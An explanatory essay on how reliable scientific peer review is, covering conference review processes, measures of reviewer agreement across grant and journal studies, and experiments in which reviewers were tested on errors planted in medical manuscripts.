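# How reliable scientific peer review is, and what that means for judging research by AI

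## What peer review decides, and why no exact test exists for it

In peer review, researchers judge the work of others in their field before a journal publishes it, a conference presents it or a funder pays for it. Employers also rely on these judgments, often using a candidate's list of papers in respected venues in place of assessing the candidate directly. Yet there is no agreed test of whether a particular judgment was right.

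Some of the most direct evidence on the question comes from machine learning, whose researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences. The best studied of these is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, or NeurIPS (NIPS until 2018). *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports 21,575 submissions to the main track, 20,518 reviewers and 5,290 acceptances, just under a quarter of submissions. The International Conference on Learning Representations, ICLR (2026), collected 76,139 reviews for its 2026 meeting and accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions, or 27.4%. Many authors withdrew their papers before a decision, and about 39% of the papers that reached one were accepted.

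### Work that comes with an exact test

A *crisp predicate* is a yes-or-no test, fixed in advance, that gives the same answer to everyone who applies it correctly. Mathematically, it is a function that takes a piece of work, sometimes with a *certificate* (extra information that makes checking possible), and returns yes or no.

A filled-in Sudoku has an exact test. Each row, column and box must contain every digit from 1 to 9, and the puzzle's original digits must be unchanged. A child and a computer reach the same answer, and neither needs to know how the solver found the solution.

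A certificate is useful when a claim is hard to check on its own. To check that 8,051 is not a prime number, someone who has only the number must search for a divisor, but someone who also has the certificate 83 needs just one division (8,051 = 83 × 97). Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, uses divisors as an example of what complexity theorists call a checking relation, written R(x, y), where x is the question and y is the certificate. The class NP consists of the questions for which every "yes" has a reasonably short certificate that can be checked quickly. Someone who fails to produce a divisor has not shown that the number is prime.

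Mathematical proofs fit the same pattern once someone writes them in a formal language. The theorem is the claim and the proof is the certificate. A proof-checking program checks that each line follows from the axioms or from earlier lines by a permitted rule, even when the proof is too long for any person to read. Passing this check shows only that the formal statement has a valid proof. A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 passes as readily as a proof of a famous conjecture, and a person still has to judge whether the formal statement captures what the mathematician meant.

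Cook points out that a fast method for solving NP problems would let computers find a formal proof of any theorem that has one of reasonable length. He adds that similar remarks apply to designing airplane wings, creating physical theories and composing music, where the question is how far "an efficient algorithm for recognizing a good result can be found". Nobody has found one for research papers. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, writes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that the ease of training an AI system on a task depends on how verifiable the task is. The first condition he lists is that everyone agrees what a good solution looks like. Sudoku meets that condition but a research paper generally does not, so science relies on a different kind of *verifier* (any person, committee or program that judges whether work meets a standard).

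### How a conference reaches a verdict

NeurIPS takes about three months to decide on a paper. Authors submit by a fixed deadline and leave out their names so that reviewers do not know whose work they are judging. In 2014 the deadline was June 6 and authors had their decisions on September 9. The timeline in *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024) allots three weeks to assigning papers, three to reviewing, two to early discussion and extra reviews, one to the authors' reply, two to further discussion, one to final decisions and a last week to cooling off.

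Assignment begins with bidding: reviewers look through the submissions and mark those they would like to read. Software then combines the bids with other information. Shah, Tabibian and colleagues (2017), in *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process*, give the formula for that year:

match = bid × (affinity + subject overlap)

Affinity measures how well the paper fits the reviewer's own publications, and subject overlap measures how well it fits their chosen subject areas. Both run from 0 to 1. The bid runs from 0.25 to 1, so a reluctant reviewer's match score can fall to a quarter of an eager one's. Who reviews a paper therefore depends partly on chance, and the chairs suspect they added more random variation in 2025, when they relied less on bids because there was evidence that some reviewers were colluding.

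Cortes and Lawrence chaired the 2014 conference and describe its rules in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Each paper had at least three reviewers, and no reviewer had more than five papers. For each paper, reviewers wrote a report, gave a score from 1 to 10 and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

Next the authors reply. Under the current NeurIPS main track handbook (2026), they may write up to 10,000 characters in answer to each review and may report new results, but they may not revise the paper. The reviewers read the reply, discuss the paper among themselves and can change their scores.

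An *area chair*, a senior committee member, weighs all this and recommends a decision. NeurIPS tells area chairs not to focus too much on scores, to judge the quality of each review and to counter prejudice against unfashionable subjects. Area chairs rarely overrule reviewers who all agree, but the 2025 chairs describe overrides in both directions: area chairs argued for papers that reviewers disliked, and recommended rejecting highly rated papers after spotting problems that the reviewers had missed. The recommendation can be tentative. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the 2021 form, which let an area chair accept a paper and note that a rejection would also be fine. More senior chairs compare recommendations across the conference and settle the doubtful cases.

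Journals use the same basic process on a looser schedule. An editor, whose role Shah and colleagues liken to the area chair's, sends the manuscript to a few referees and may ask the authors to revise it, sometimes more than once, before deciding. Journals accept papers on a rolling basis, as NeurIPS (2026) notes in announcing its journal track. Grant panels judge proposals for work that has not been done yet. Panel members typically score the applications, meet to discuss them and rank them, and the funder supports as many as its budget allows.

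### What reviewers judge

NeurIPS has long named four review criteria: quality, clarity, originality and significance. Some come much closer than others to being a clear yes-or-no test.

Quality comes closest to having an exact test. It covers whether the paper is technically sound and whether the evidence supports the claims. A formal proof can be tested exactly, and anyone with the code and enough computing power can rerun many experiments. But whether an experiment supports the paper's conclusion is a matter of judgment. Reviewers also don't check everything that could be checked. In its reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) says that reviewers of theory papers are "not expected to verify every line", and on the 2014 scale a reviewer could be "fairly confident" without having checked the mathematics carefully.

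Reviewers can prove that a paper is not original by finding an earlier one with the same result, and anyone can confirm this by comparing the two. They cannot prove that a paper is original, because a reviewer who finds no earlier paper may not have looked in the right place. Reviewers must also judge how large a difference from earlier work counts as original. NeurIPS gives the example of a paper showing that a linear classifier, a program that sorts data by drawing a straight boundary, cannot separate groups whose true boundary is curved. That result is provable, easy to state and important, but it lacks originality because it would surprise no one.

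How clear a paper is depends on the reader. According to the guidelines, a superbly written paper lets an expert reproduce its results. Trying to reproduce them is the closest thing to a test of clarity, but it could take weeks, and the outcome would depend on the expert.

Significance is the hardest criterion to test exactly. Reviewers must predict whether other people will use the ideas or build on them, and the evidence that would settle this doesn't exist yet when the committee votes. Dropping the criterion would bring review closer to an exact test. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention the option of reviewing for technical correctness alone, as the journal *PLOS ONE* does, but readers would then have to find the important papers themselves.

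Even if reviewers could score all four criteria perfectly, they would still need a rule for combining the scores, and the review form has never contained one. In 2014 reviewers discussed the four criteria in words and then gave a single number, and the definitions of the numbers described the reviewer's attitude as much as the paper. A 9 meant "I will fight for acceptance", a 6 meant that leaving the paper out "would be no great loss", and a 2 meant "I will fight for rejection." Other parts of the scale were circular. An 8 was a paper in the top half of accepted papers, and a 5 was just below the acceptance threshold, but both the set of accepted papers and the threshold depend on the scores.

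The 2016 chairs replaced the single number with four separate scores and left area chairs to combine them. The 2026 form has four scores from 1 to 4 and an overall score from 1 to 6. An overall score of 4, "borderline accept", is for a technically sound paper whose reasons for acceptance outweigh its reasons for rejection, and reviewers decide how much weight to give each reason.

The missing rule can produce disagreement by itself. Imagine two papers and two reviewers who agree on every component:

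| | Quality | Clarity | Originality | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper X | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Paper Y | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

One reviewer gives quality half the weight and splits the rest evenly, so X scores 3.17 and Y scores 2.5. The other gives significance half the weight, which swaps the totals, and neither reviewer has made a mistake. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that different weightings explain part of the disagreement among real reviewers, and they propose that the committee agree on a formula in advance. This would remove one source of disagreement, although choosing the formula would still be a choice of values. NeurIPS has since moved partly in the opposite direction. In *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), its organizers call area chairs "definers and upholders of standards" and plan forums where each subfield works out its own standards.

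### Reliability and validity

Without an exact test, a verifier can be reliable without being valid. *Reliability* is how far repeated, independent judgments of the same work agree. *Validity* is how far judgments track what they are meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. Cortes and Lawrence give an example from peer review: two committees that both accepted papers based on the number of references would agree with each other, but their decisions would be worthless.

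The usual measure of reliability is the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the works judged. It is 0 if scores have nothing to do with which paper the reviewer read, and 1 if all reviewers give the same paper the same score. The 2014 data show how it works. Cortes and Lawrence modeled each score as a sum of three parts:

score = f + b + e

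Here f is the part of the score that all the paper's reviewers share, b is the reviewer's habitual harshness or generosity, and e is that reviewer's particular opinion of the paper. From about 6,000 scores, they estimated the variances (a measure of spread) as 1.28 for f, 0.24 for b and 1.27 for e. The ICC for a single reviewer's raw score is 1.28 / (1.28 + 0.24 + 1.27), or about 0.46. Correcting for harsh and generous reviewers raises it to 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or about 0.50.

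Cortes and Lawrence call f, the part of a score that all reviewers would share, the paper's objective quality. *Latent quality* is a more cautious term, because the model doesn't show why reviewers agree. If every reviewer overrates papers on fashionable topics, the excess becomes part of f and raises the ICC.

*Noise* is error that varies from one judgment to the next, and *bias* is error that leans in one direction. When a right answer exists, the average squared error of a judgment equals the bias squared plus the variance of the noise. Suppose reviewers overrate a certain kind of paper by one point on average, and their noise has a variance of 1. One reviewer's expected squared error is then 1 + 1 = 2. Averaging four independent reviewers cuts the noise variance to a quarter but doesn't change the bias, so the total is 1.25, and adding more reviewers can't bring it below 1. The remaining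 error is *shared error*, a mistake that several reviewers make in the same direction. An individual reviewer's harshness, by contrast, acts as noise across a whole conference, because authors get harsh or lenient reviewers by luck.

Cortes and Lawrence doubt that a conference should always want its committees to agree more. They argue that if mistakes are unavoidable, scattered ones may do less damage, because consistent ones could shut out the same type of paper every time. The argument is good as long as authors can try again elsewhere, but a student who needs a publication this year may not have time to.

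### Substitutes for a right answer

There is "no ground truth ranking of the papers", as Shah and colleagues put it, so researchers who study peer review can't measure its validity by applying an exact test to every paper and counting the wrong verdicts. They make do with agreement between judges, the detection of known errors, and later outcomes.

To measure agreement, organizers give the same paper to separate reviewers or committees. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe the 2014 NeurIPS experiment as a "noise audit". When they repeated it in 2021, they found that about half of the accepted papers would have changed under a second committee. Disagreement between committees sets a minimum error rate. If each paper has a right answer, exactly one committee is wrong whenever two split, so committees that split on 20% of papers must get at least 10% of their verdicts wrong. The actual error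 rate can be higher, because committees that agree can both be wrong. For a borderline paper, there may be no right answer.

Studies of error detection do have an exact test, though a limited one. A researcher inserts mistakes into a manuscript, or picks a paper with known mistakes, and counts how many the reviewers report. This is direct evidence of validity, but only for the part of quality that consists of identifiable mistakes. Duplicate review sometimes gives similar evidence by accident. Beygelzimer and colleagues found disagreements that were not differences of taste, because one committee had caught an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed.

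Later outcomes are the closest measure of a paper's significance. Cortes and Lawrence counted how often other papers had cited the 2014 submissions after seven years, but acknowledged that citations don't capture a paper's use in industry and public policy. Citations are also a poor guide to correctness, because researchers sometimes cite papers to dispute them. Acceptance at a prominent conference can also bring a paper more readers, so the committee's decision may affect the outcome used to test it.

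## How far reviewers agree about the same work

In 1981 Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon published a study in *Science* that tested whether a second group of reviewers would agree with the first. They took 150 grant proposals that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had recently decided on, 50 each from chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. The NSF had funded half of them. With a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, they recruited about four new reviewers per proposal and collected ratings by mail, as the NSF had done.

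They then ranked the 50 proposals in each field twice, once by the NSF reviewers' average rating and once by the new reviewers'. They counted a reversal when a proposal fell in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. A quarter of the proposals were reversals, compared with the half expected by chance. They concluded that a proposal's fate depended about as much on the "luck of the reviewer draw" as on the merits of the proposal and the applicant.

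Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, objected that no funding decision had actually been reversed. NSF program directors read the reviewers' comments as well as their ratings, and average ratings accounted for 92% of the variation in funding decisions in chemical dynamics but only 70% in solid-state physics. The directors also chose from a different mix of proposals, since the NSF funded 36% to 41% of new proposals in these fields in 1975, not half. Harnad added that the count of reversals added no information to the correlations between the two sets of average ratings, which were 0.60 in chemical dynamics, 0.66 in economics and 0.62 in solid-state physics.

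If the averages follow a bell curve, two rankings with correlation ρ place a share arccos(ρ)/π of the proposals in the top half of one and the bottom half of the other. For ρ = 0.63 that share is 28%, close to the observed quarter. The correlation and the reversal rate therefore reflect the same amount of disagreement, even though the first sounds respectable and the second alarming.

### From one reviewer to several

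Those correlations compare averages, and individual reviewers agree much less. In the survey *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions*, first published in 1991, Cicchetti (1993) calculated the single-reviewer reliability for each field and each set of reviews in the NSF project. The values ranged from 0.18 for blind reviews in chemical dynamics to 0.37 in economics, where reviewers agreed with each other at least as much as those in physics did.

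The Spearman-Brown formula connects the reliability of one reviewer to the reliability of an average. Call the variance that comes from differences between proposals T, and the variance that comes from everything else E. One reviewer's reliability is r = T/(T + E). Averaging J independent reviewers leaves T alone and divides E by J, so the reliability of the average is T/(T + E/J), which is the same as

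reliability of the average = J·r / (1 + (J − 1)·r)

With r = 0.34 and three reviewers, the formula gives a reliability of 1.02/1.68, or 0.61, for their average score. The NSF project provides a check on the formula, because the correlation between the averages of two independent groups of reviewers should match the reliability of those averages. Applied to Cicchetti's values for the open reviews, the formula predicts correlations of 0.64, 0.68 and 0.65 in the three fields. The observed correlations were only slightly lower.

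Many researchers treat 0.75 as the threshold for good reliability, and by the formula, reaching it takes 3(1 − r)/r reviewers, rounded up. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) lists single-reviewer reliabilities from earlier studies of grant review, including 0.17 for 2,331 proposals to the Australian Research Council. At 0.17 a funder needs 15 reviewers per proposal, and at 0.37 it needs 6. Most funders use three or four. Even 15 reviewers would not remove the errors they share, which the formula counts as part of T.

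### Agreement on journal manuscripts

Journal reviewers agree about as much as grant reviewers. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 70 measurements of agreement from 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean ICC was 0.34. Some of the studies instead reported Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on categorical verdicts such as accept or reject. Kappa is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The mean kappa was 0.17. If two reviewers each accept half of all papers, they would agree on 50% by chance, and a kappa of 0.17 means they agree on about 58%.

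The true average may be lower than 0.34, because larger studies found less agreement. When Bornmann and colleagues used a method that gives large studies more weight, the mean fell to 0.23. Studies that described their rating scale also reported lower reliability than studies that did not. Bornmann and colleagues concluded that reports of high agreement deserve less trust than reports of low agreement. However, they probably made the pooled figure slightly too low by squaring ordinary correlations between reviewers to make them comparable with ICCs. Under the usual model, the correlation between two reviewers already equals the ICC. The squaring affects only 9 of the 44 coefficients behind the pooled figure.

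Reviewers seem to agree more easily on bad manuscripts than on good ones. In the samples that Cicchetti compared, when one reviewer favored acceptance, the other agreed between 44% and 66% of the time. When one favored rejection, the other agreed between 70% and 78% of the time. Part of this gap comes from how often reviewers reject papers. A reviewer who rejected 70% of papers at random would agree with 70% of a colleague's rejections and only 30% of the acceptances.

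### The study that found no agreement

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, reported the least agreement. They recreated the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) review process and had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications. They found no agreement between reviewers in either scores or written critiques. The estimated single-reviewer reliability was 0, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14.

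The NIH had funded all 25 applications on the first or second submission, and Erosheva and colleagues argue that this alone could produce a measured reliability of zero. The problem is *range restriction*, the drop in a measured correlation when researchers study only works of similar quality. Suppose that across all applications T is 34 and E is 66, for a reliability of 0.34. Among applications of nearly equal quality, T might be only 4, while E stays at 66. The reliability is then 4/70, or 0.06, even though the reviewers judge just as they did before.

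Standard methods can estimate T as exactly zero when its true value is small. They take the spread of the applications' average scores and subtract the spread that reviewer noise alone would produce. With only two or three reviewers per application, the averages sometimes happen to be closer together than noise alone would predict. The subtraction then gives a negative number, which the methods report as zero.

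Erosheva and colleagues demonstrated the effect with scores from two sets of applications that each covered the full range, 2,076 to the NIH and 72 that the American Institute of Biological Sciences had reviewed for another funder. Single-reviewer reliability was 0.34 in the NIH set and 0.37 in the other, so the average of three reviewers had a reliability of 0.61 and 0.64, respectively. They then ranked the applications by average score and removed the weakest. When less than about the top 70% remained, the estimated reliability was zero in both sets.

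This demonstration probably overstates the effect of range restriction in Pier's study, because Erosheva and colleagues selected applications by the same scores whose agreement they then measured. Removing every application below a certain average directly narrows the spread of the averages. The NIH had picked Pier's applications using other reviewers' scores, which only imperfectly predict new reviewers' scores, so more real variation should have remained. As a rough calculation, if the NIH funds the top 18% of applications on scores with a reliability of 0.61, and everything follows a bell curve, selection removes about half of T and single-reviewer reliability falls from 0.34 to about 0.21. If the NIH's scores had a reliability of 0.80, it would fall to about 0.16. Both values are slightly above Pier's interval, so range restriction explains much of the drop but perhaps not all of it.

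A larger experiment also suggests that reviewers agree little about good proposals. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) analyzed scores that 412 scientists had given to 48 NIH proposals. Each proposal had about 26 reviewers, which avoided the problem of estimating T from two or three scores. The proposals also varied more in quality than those in Pier's study, because the NIH had funded half of them at once and turned down the other half. The scientists saw the original version of any proposal that was funded after revision. Forscher and colleagues estimated that the average score of three reviewers has a reliability of only 0.2, and that reaching 0.5 takes 12 reviewers. By the Spearman-Brown formula, these estimates imply a reliability of about 0.08 for a single reviewer.

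These proposals were still mostly of medium to high quality, and the reviewers knew that no money depended on their scores. Even so, the result makes Pier's finding hard to dismiss as chance. Together, the NIH studies suggest that reviewers can separate strong proposals from weak ones moderately well but can barely rank the strong ones, which are the ones funders have to choose between. Erosheva and colleagues point out that the NIH asks reviewers to place each proposal on a scale that covers every possible submission, so reviewers may never attempt fine distinctions near the top. They might do better if they compared strong proposals directly with each other.

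Reviewers in Forscher's data agreed most about the applicant. The applicant score had a reliability of around 0.3 with three reviewers, while the score for a proposal's significance needed 17 to 21 reviewers to reach even 0.5. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers judge applicants by counting publications and past grants, which is easy to do consistently. They point out that such shortcuts are reliable but not necessarily valid.

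### A study that found high agreement

Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, reached a much more favorable conclusion. They studied 24,897 proposals to a European Union program for training researchers and helping them move between countries. Three experts separately scored each proposal from 0 to 100, then met to agree on a final score. For the median proposal, the experts' separate scores differed from the mean of the three by an average of 5.4 points. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.67.

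Reviewers can give the same proposal similar scores and still have low reliability. If nearly all proposals get about 80 points, reviewers' scores will be close whether or not the reviewers can tell the proposals apart. Among the four Norwegian research funders studied in *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the Foundation Dam had the smallest absolute differences between reviewers but the lowest single-reviewer reliability, 0.18, because its scores were also the most tightly bunched.

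The Marie Curie ICC is stronger evidence, but its meaning depends on whether 0.67 is the reliability of one expert or of the average of three. The average fits the other figures better. Final scores had a standard deviation of 11 points, so if a single expert's reliability were 0.67, experts' scores would typically be about 4.7 points from their joint mean, which is less than Pina and colleagues observed. If 0.67 is the reliability of three experts together, the figure for one is 0.40, which would put the program at the top of the usual range rather than above it.

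Hesselberg and colleagues found single-reviewer reliabilities between 0.18 and 0.29 at the Norwegian funders. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) reports a single-reviewer reliability of 0.26 for 23,414 ratings at the Austrian Science Fund. The table applies the Spearman-Brown formula to these and the other results.

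| Work reviewed | One reviewer | Average of three | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF proposals (Cicchetti) | 0.18–0.37 | 0.40–0.64 | 6–14 |
| Austrian proposals (Mutz and colleagues) | 0.26 | 0.51 | 9 |
| Norwegian proposals (Hesselberg and colleagues) | 0.18–0.29 | 0.40–0.55 | 8–14 |
| NIH proposals, full range (Erosheva and colleagues) | 0.34 | 0.61 | 6 |
| NIH proposals, medium to high quality (Forscher and colleagues) | about 0.08 | 0.20 | about 36 |
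| Marie Curie proposals (Pina and colleagues) | probably 0.40 | 0.67 | 5 |
| Journal manuscripts (Bornmann and colleagues) | 0.34 | 0.61 | 6 |
| NeurIPS papers, 2014 (Cortes and Lawrence) | 0.46 | 0.72 | 4 |

The NeurIPS figure is the highest in the table, but Cortes and Lawrence estimated it with a different model, using scores that reviewers could change after discussion. Erosheva and colleagues call 0.61 good, on a scale where "good" starts at 0.60, but it is below the 0.75 threshold that Hesselberg and colleagues use.

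### Why reviewers differ

Reviewers may disagree because some are harsher than others. Hesselberg and colleagues tested this and other explanations on the largest collection of grant reviews in this literature, 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications between 2013 and 2024. Their main analysis used the 89,284 reviews that remained after they removed incomplete and unusable records. Reviewers scored applications from 1 to 7, and each score was on average 0.57 points away from the mean score for that application. Hesselberg and colleagues then examined what made this distance larger or smaller.

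Stable differences between reviewers accounted for 3.1% of the variation in distance, and differences between applications accounted for 24.1%. Differences between funders accounted for another 17.0%, nearly all of it because of one small foundation with 12 reviewers. More than half of the variation (55.2%) was not explained by any stable feature of the reviewer, application or funder.

These percentages divide up the variation in disagreement, not the variation in scores. If half of all reviewers always scored half a point too high and the other half always scored half a point too low, harshness and generosity would cause all the disagreement. But every reviewer would be about equally far from the average, so the share for reviewers would be close to zero. The figure of 3.1% therefore can't show by itself that harsh reviewers cause little of the disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues tested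 this more directly by adjusting every reviewer's scores to remove habitual harshness or generosity, and disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. Cortes and Lawrence also found that habitual harshness was by far the smallest of the three components they estimated in the NeurIPS 2014 scores.

Most disagreement thus depends on the particular pairing of reviewer and application, and few general features of either predict it. Hesselberg and colleagues registered 15 predictions in advance, and the data supported four. They expected specialists to agree more than general panel members, but specialists disagreed about 15% more. Specialists may notice problems that informed people judge differently, or funders may send them the most complicated applications. Reviewers assigned to study an application in depth disagreed about 6% less. Disagreement was about 13% higher in the humanities than in mathematics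 and the natural sciences, although nearly all the data for that comparison come from one funder, the Research Council of Norway.

Reviewers also tend to give worse scores when they know the subject better. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016) found this in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* by comparing 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications with the reviewers' ratings of their own expertise. One explanation is that specialists find more weaknesses. This strictness would not show up as a fixed trait, because the same person may be a specialist on one application and a relative outsider on the next.

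Reviewers also turn what they find into scores differently, so two careful and consistent reviewers can still disagree about the same application. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues counted the strengths and weaknesses in each written critique and compared the counts with the score. Pier explained in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that reviewers were "internally very consistent" but that different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

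People who know a paper intimately also disagree about it, so careless reading can't fully explain why reviewers disagree. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, in *How do Authors’ Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors’ Perceptions*, asked researchers who had submitted several papers to NeurIPS in 2021 to rank them by scientific contribution. When two people had written the same two papers together, they disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time, compared with the half expected from guessing. Under the bell-curve formula used for the NSF proposals, that rate corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between the co-authors' opinions, about the same as the correlation between two NeurIPS reviewers in 2014 after Cortes and Lawrence corrected for harshness.

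Each co-author may favor the paper on which they did more of the work. Their joint papers may also be closer in quality than two papers drawn at random, which would make them harder to rank. But co-authors had months to understand the work, while a reviewer may have a few hours. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that judging the quality of papers may be a task with "no objectively right answer".

### Error or legitimate difference

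Critics of peer review usually treat disagreement between reviewers as measurement error. They assume that each proposal has a quality for reviewers to measure, and that reviewers who disagree are measuring it badly. Hesselberg and colleagues quote a 2008 article in which Herbert Marsh and two co-authors call low agreement the "most basic, broadly supported, and damning" criticism of grant review.

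The philosopher Thomas Kuhn gave reasons to doubt this picture in the 1970s. He argued that scientists choosing between rival theories share criteria such as accuracy, simplicity, breadth and fruitfulness, but that these criteria do not determine the choice. Two scientists can reasonably disagree about whether a theory is simple, or about how much simplicity matters compared with accuracy.

In *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, the philosopher Carole Lee argues that some disagreement is appropriate even among experts in one discipline. As Hill summarizes Lee's argument in *Disagreements in peer review*, reviewers from different specialties can read the same work in different but equally valid ways, and they can differ on what makes it novel, sound or significant. For example, one reviewer may look for novelty in the method and another in the conclusion, so they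 give the same paper different scores for novelty.

Stephen Cole, one of the researchers behind the NSF experiment, attributed low reliability to a lack of agreement in every field about what matters at the research frontier. In a commentary printed with Cicchetti's survey, he noted that the two referees at *Physical Review Letters*, a leading physics journal, agreed on whether to publish in only 10% to 15% of cases. He wrote that physics journals generally respond by publishing most of what they receive and letting readers decide. Sociology journals, he argued, reject most papers on the advice of two or three people, and many of those rejections are unjustified.

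If reviewers differ mainly in how they weigh criteria, the agreed formula that Cortes and Lawrence propose would help. In *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (2021), Ritesh Noothigattu, Nihar Shah and Ariel Procaccia show how to derive such a formula from the reviews. They fit a single function to all the reviews, which turns a reviewer's scores on each criterion into an overall recommendation. The function represents the community's typical weighting, and the conference can apply it to every review in place of the reviewer's own, though any disagreement about the criteria themselves remains. They recommend fitting the function by minimizing the sum of the absolute differences between its output and the reviewers' recommendations, partly because a reviewer then has nothing to gain by exaggerating.

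The two readings of reviewer disagreement have the same consequence for an applicant. Lee accepts that when reviewers legitimately differ, the outcome can still be "an arbitrary result of which reviewer perspectives are brought to bear". But the remedies differ for an organizer. If the disagreement comes from errors, the organizer should seek more careful reading, better instructions or more reviewers to average. If it comes from differences in values, someone should decide whose values count, because averaging would settle that question without any discussion.

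The simplest way to separate lasting differences of opinion between reviewers from passing ones would be to ask reviewers to score the same work again after they have forgotten their first scores. If a reviewer gave it a 7 in March and a 4 in September, the gap would reflect a change in that reviewer's scoring, not a difference in values between two people. None of the agreement studies described here did this, so the unexplained 55.2% in the Norwegian data mixes both kinds of difference.

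Reviewers agree no better on separate criteria than on overall scores. Erosheva and colleagues report this from earlier research for criteria such as originality and methodology, and Forscher and colleagues found the same for significance. If reviewers differed only in how they weighted the criteria, they would agree better on the criteria than on the overall score, so different weights can't be the main cause of disagreement. Reviewers may still mean different things by "original", which would fit Lee's broader argument, but they may also simply be making errors.

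A third approach is to change one feature of a manuscript and keep the rest fixed. Cicchetti describes a 1977 experiment in which the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 reviewers manuscripts with identical introductions and methods. In some versions the results supported the field's dominant hypothesis, and in others they contradicted it. Reviewers usually recommended accepting the supportive version with moderate revisions, and rejecting the contrary version or asking for major revisions. The reviewers also expected their scores on the various criteria to have reliabilities of about 0.7, but they were between −0.07 and 0.30. Some of that shortfall comes from the design, because the manuscripts shared most of their text and there was little real variation for reviewers to agree about.

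Reviewers could also read each other's reasons and then score again in private. A reviewer who had missed a flaw would probably concede it, but one who cares more about novelty than thoroughness would have no reason to change their score. The scores need to stay private because open discussion can also produce agreement for reasons other than a missed flaw. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reported that discussion in the mock NIH panels brought members of the same panel much closer together but left different panels no closer to each other.

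## How well reviewers find errors

Researchers test reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts, because whether a paper contains a particular mistake is a matter of fact, while reviewers can reasonably disagree about its importance. In each of the main experiments, all from medical journals, the average reviewer missed most of the errors.

### Planted errors in medicine

In 1998 William Baxt and three colleagues wrote up a fictitious trial of the heart drug propranolol as a treatment for migraine. They put in 10 major and 13 minor errors and sent the manuscript to reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 who replied found about a third of the major errors on average, and 68% did not notice that the results didn't support the conclusions.

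The same year, Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn added eight errors to a paper that the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, had agreed to publish. Reviewers found about two on average, and according to *The Peer Review Process*, an overview of the subject, none found more than five.

The *BMJ* then tested whether training would help in a trial with 609 of its reviewers, described in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004). The researchers disguised three published reports of randomized trials and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. Everyone reviewed the first paper. One group then attended a full day of training, another got a training package to work through alone, and a control group got nothing. The second paper followed two to three months later, and the third about six months after that.

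| Major errors found, out of nine | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Training package | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| Training day | 2.96 | 3.18 |

Training helped reviewers find about one more error in the second paper. By the third paper, the gap had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for each group's initial performance. Reviewers who had used the training package were still more likely than the control group to recommend rejection (91% against 74%), so the training may have affected their strictness for longer than their ability to find errors. Cochrane, an organization that compiles medical evidence, examined 10 studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

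In a second analysis of the trial, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report that all the reviewers together averaged 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 major errors found per reviewer on the three papers. Reviewers most often caught biased randomization, which is assigning patients to treatments in a way that can make the groups differ from the start. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject.

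These counts probably understate what reviewers can do. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to justify rejecting the paper. The reviewers also knew they were in a study and that nobody would publish the paper, which could have made them lazier or more careful. A few recognized the original articles and searched harder for the changes. But reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors on average than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67), so the later averages come from a better group.

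A reviewer can also reach the right verdict without finding every error, because one fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper. Schroter and colleagues thought reviewers should recommend rejecting all three papers, and 70% of the reviewers who went on to a second paper had recommended rejecting the first. Missed errors matter more when an editor asks for revisions, because authors may fix the three problems the reviewers listed and leave six others in print.

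### What several reviewers find together

Journals and conferences use several reviewers partly so that one can catch what another misses. If each reviewer independently had a 29% chance of catching each major error, the average for the first *BMJ* paper, three reviewers would together find 64% of the errors, or 5.7 out of nine.

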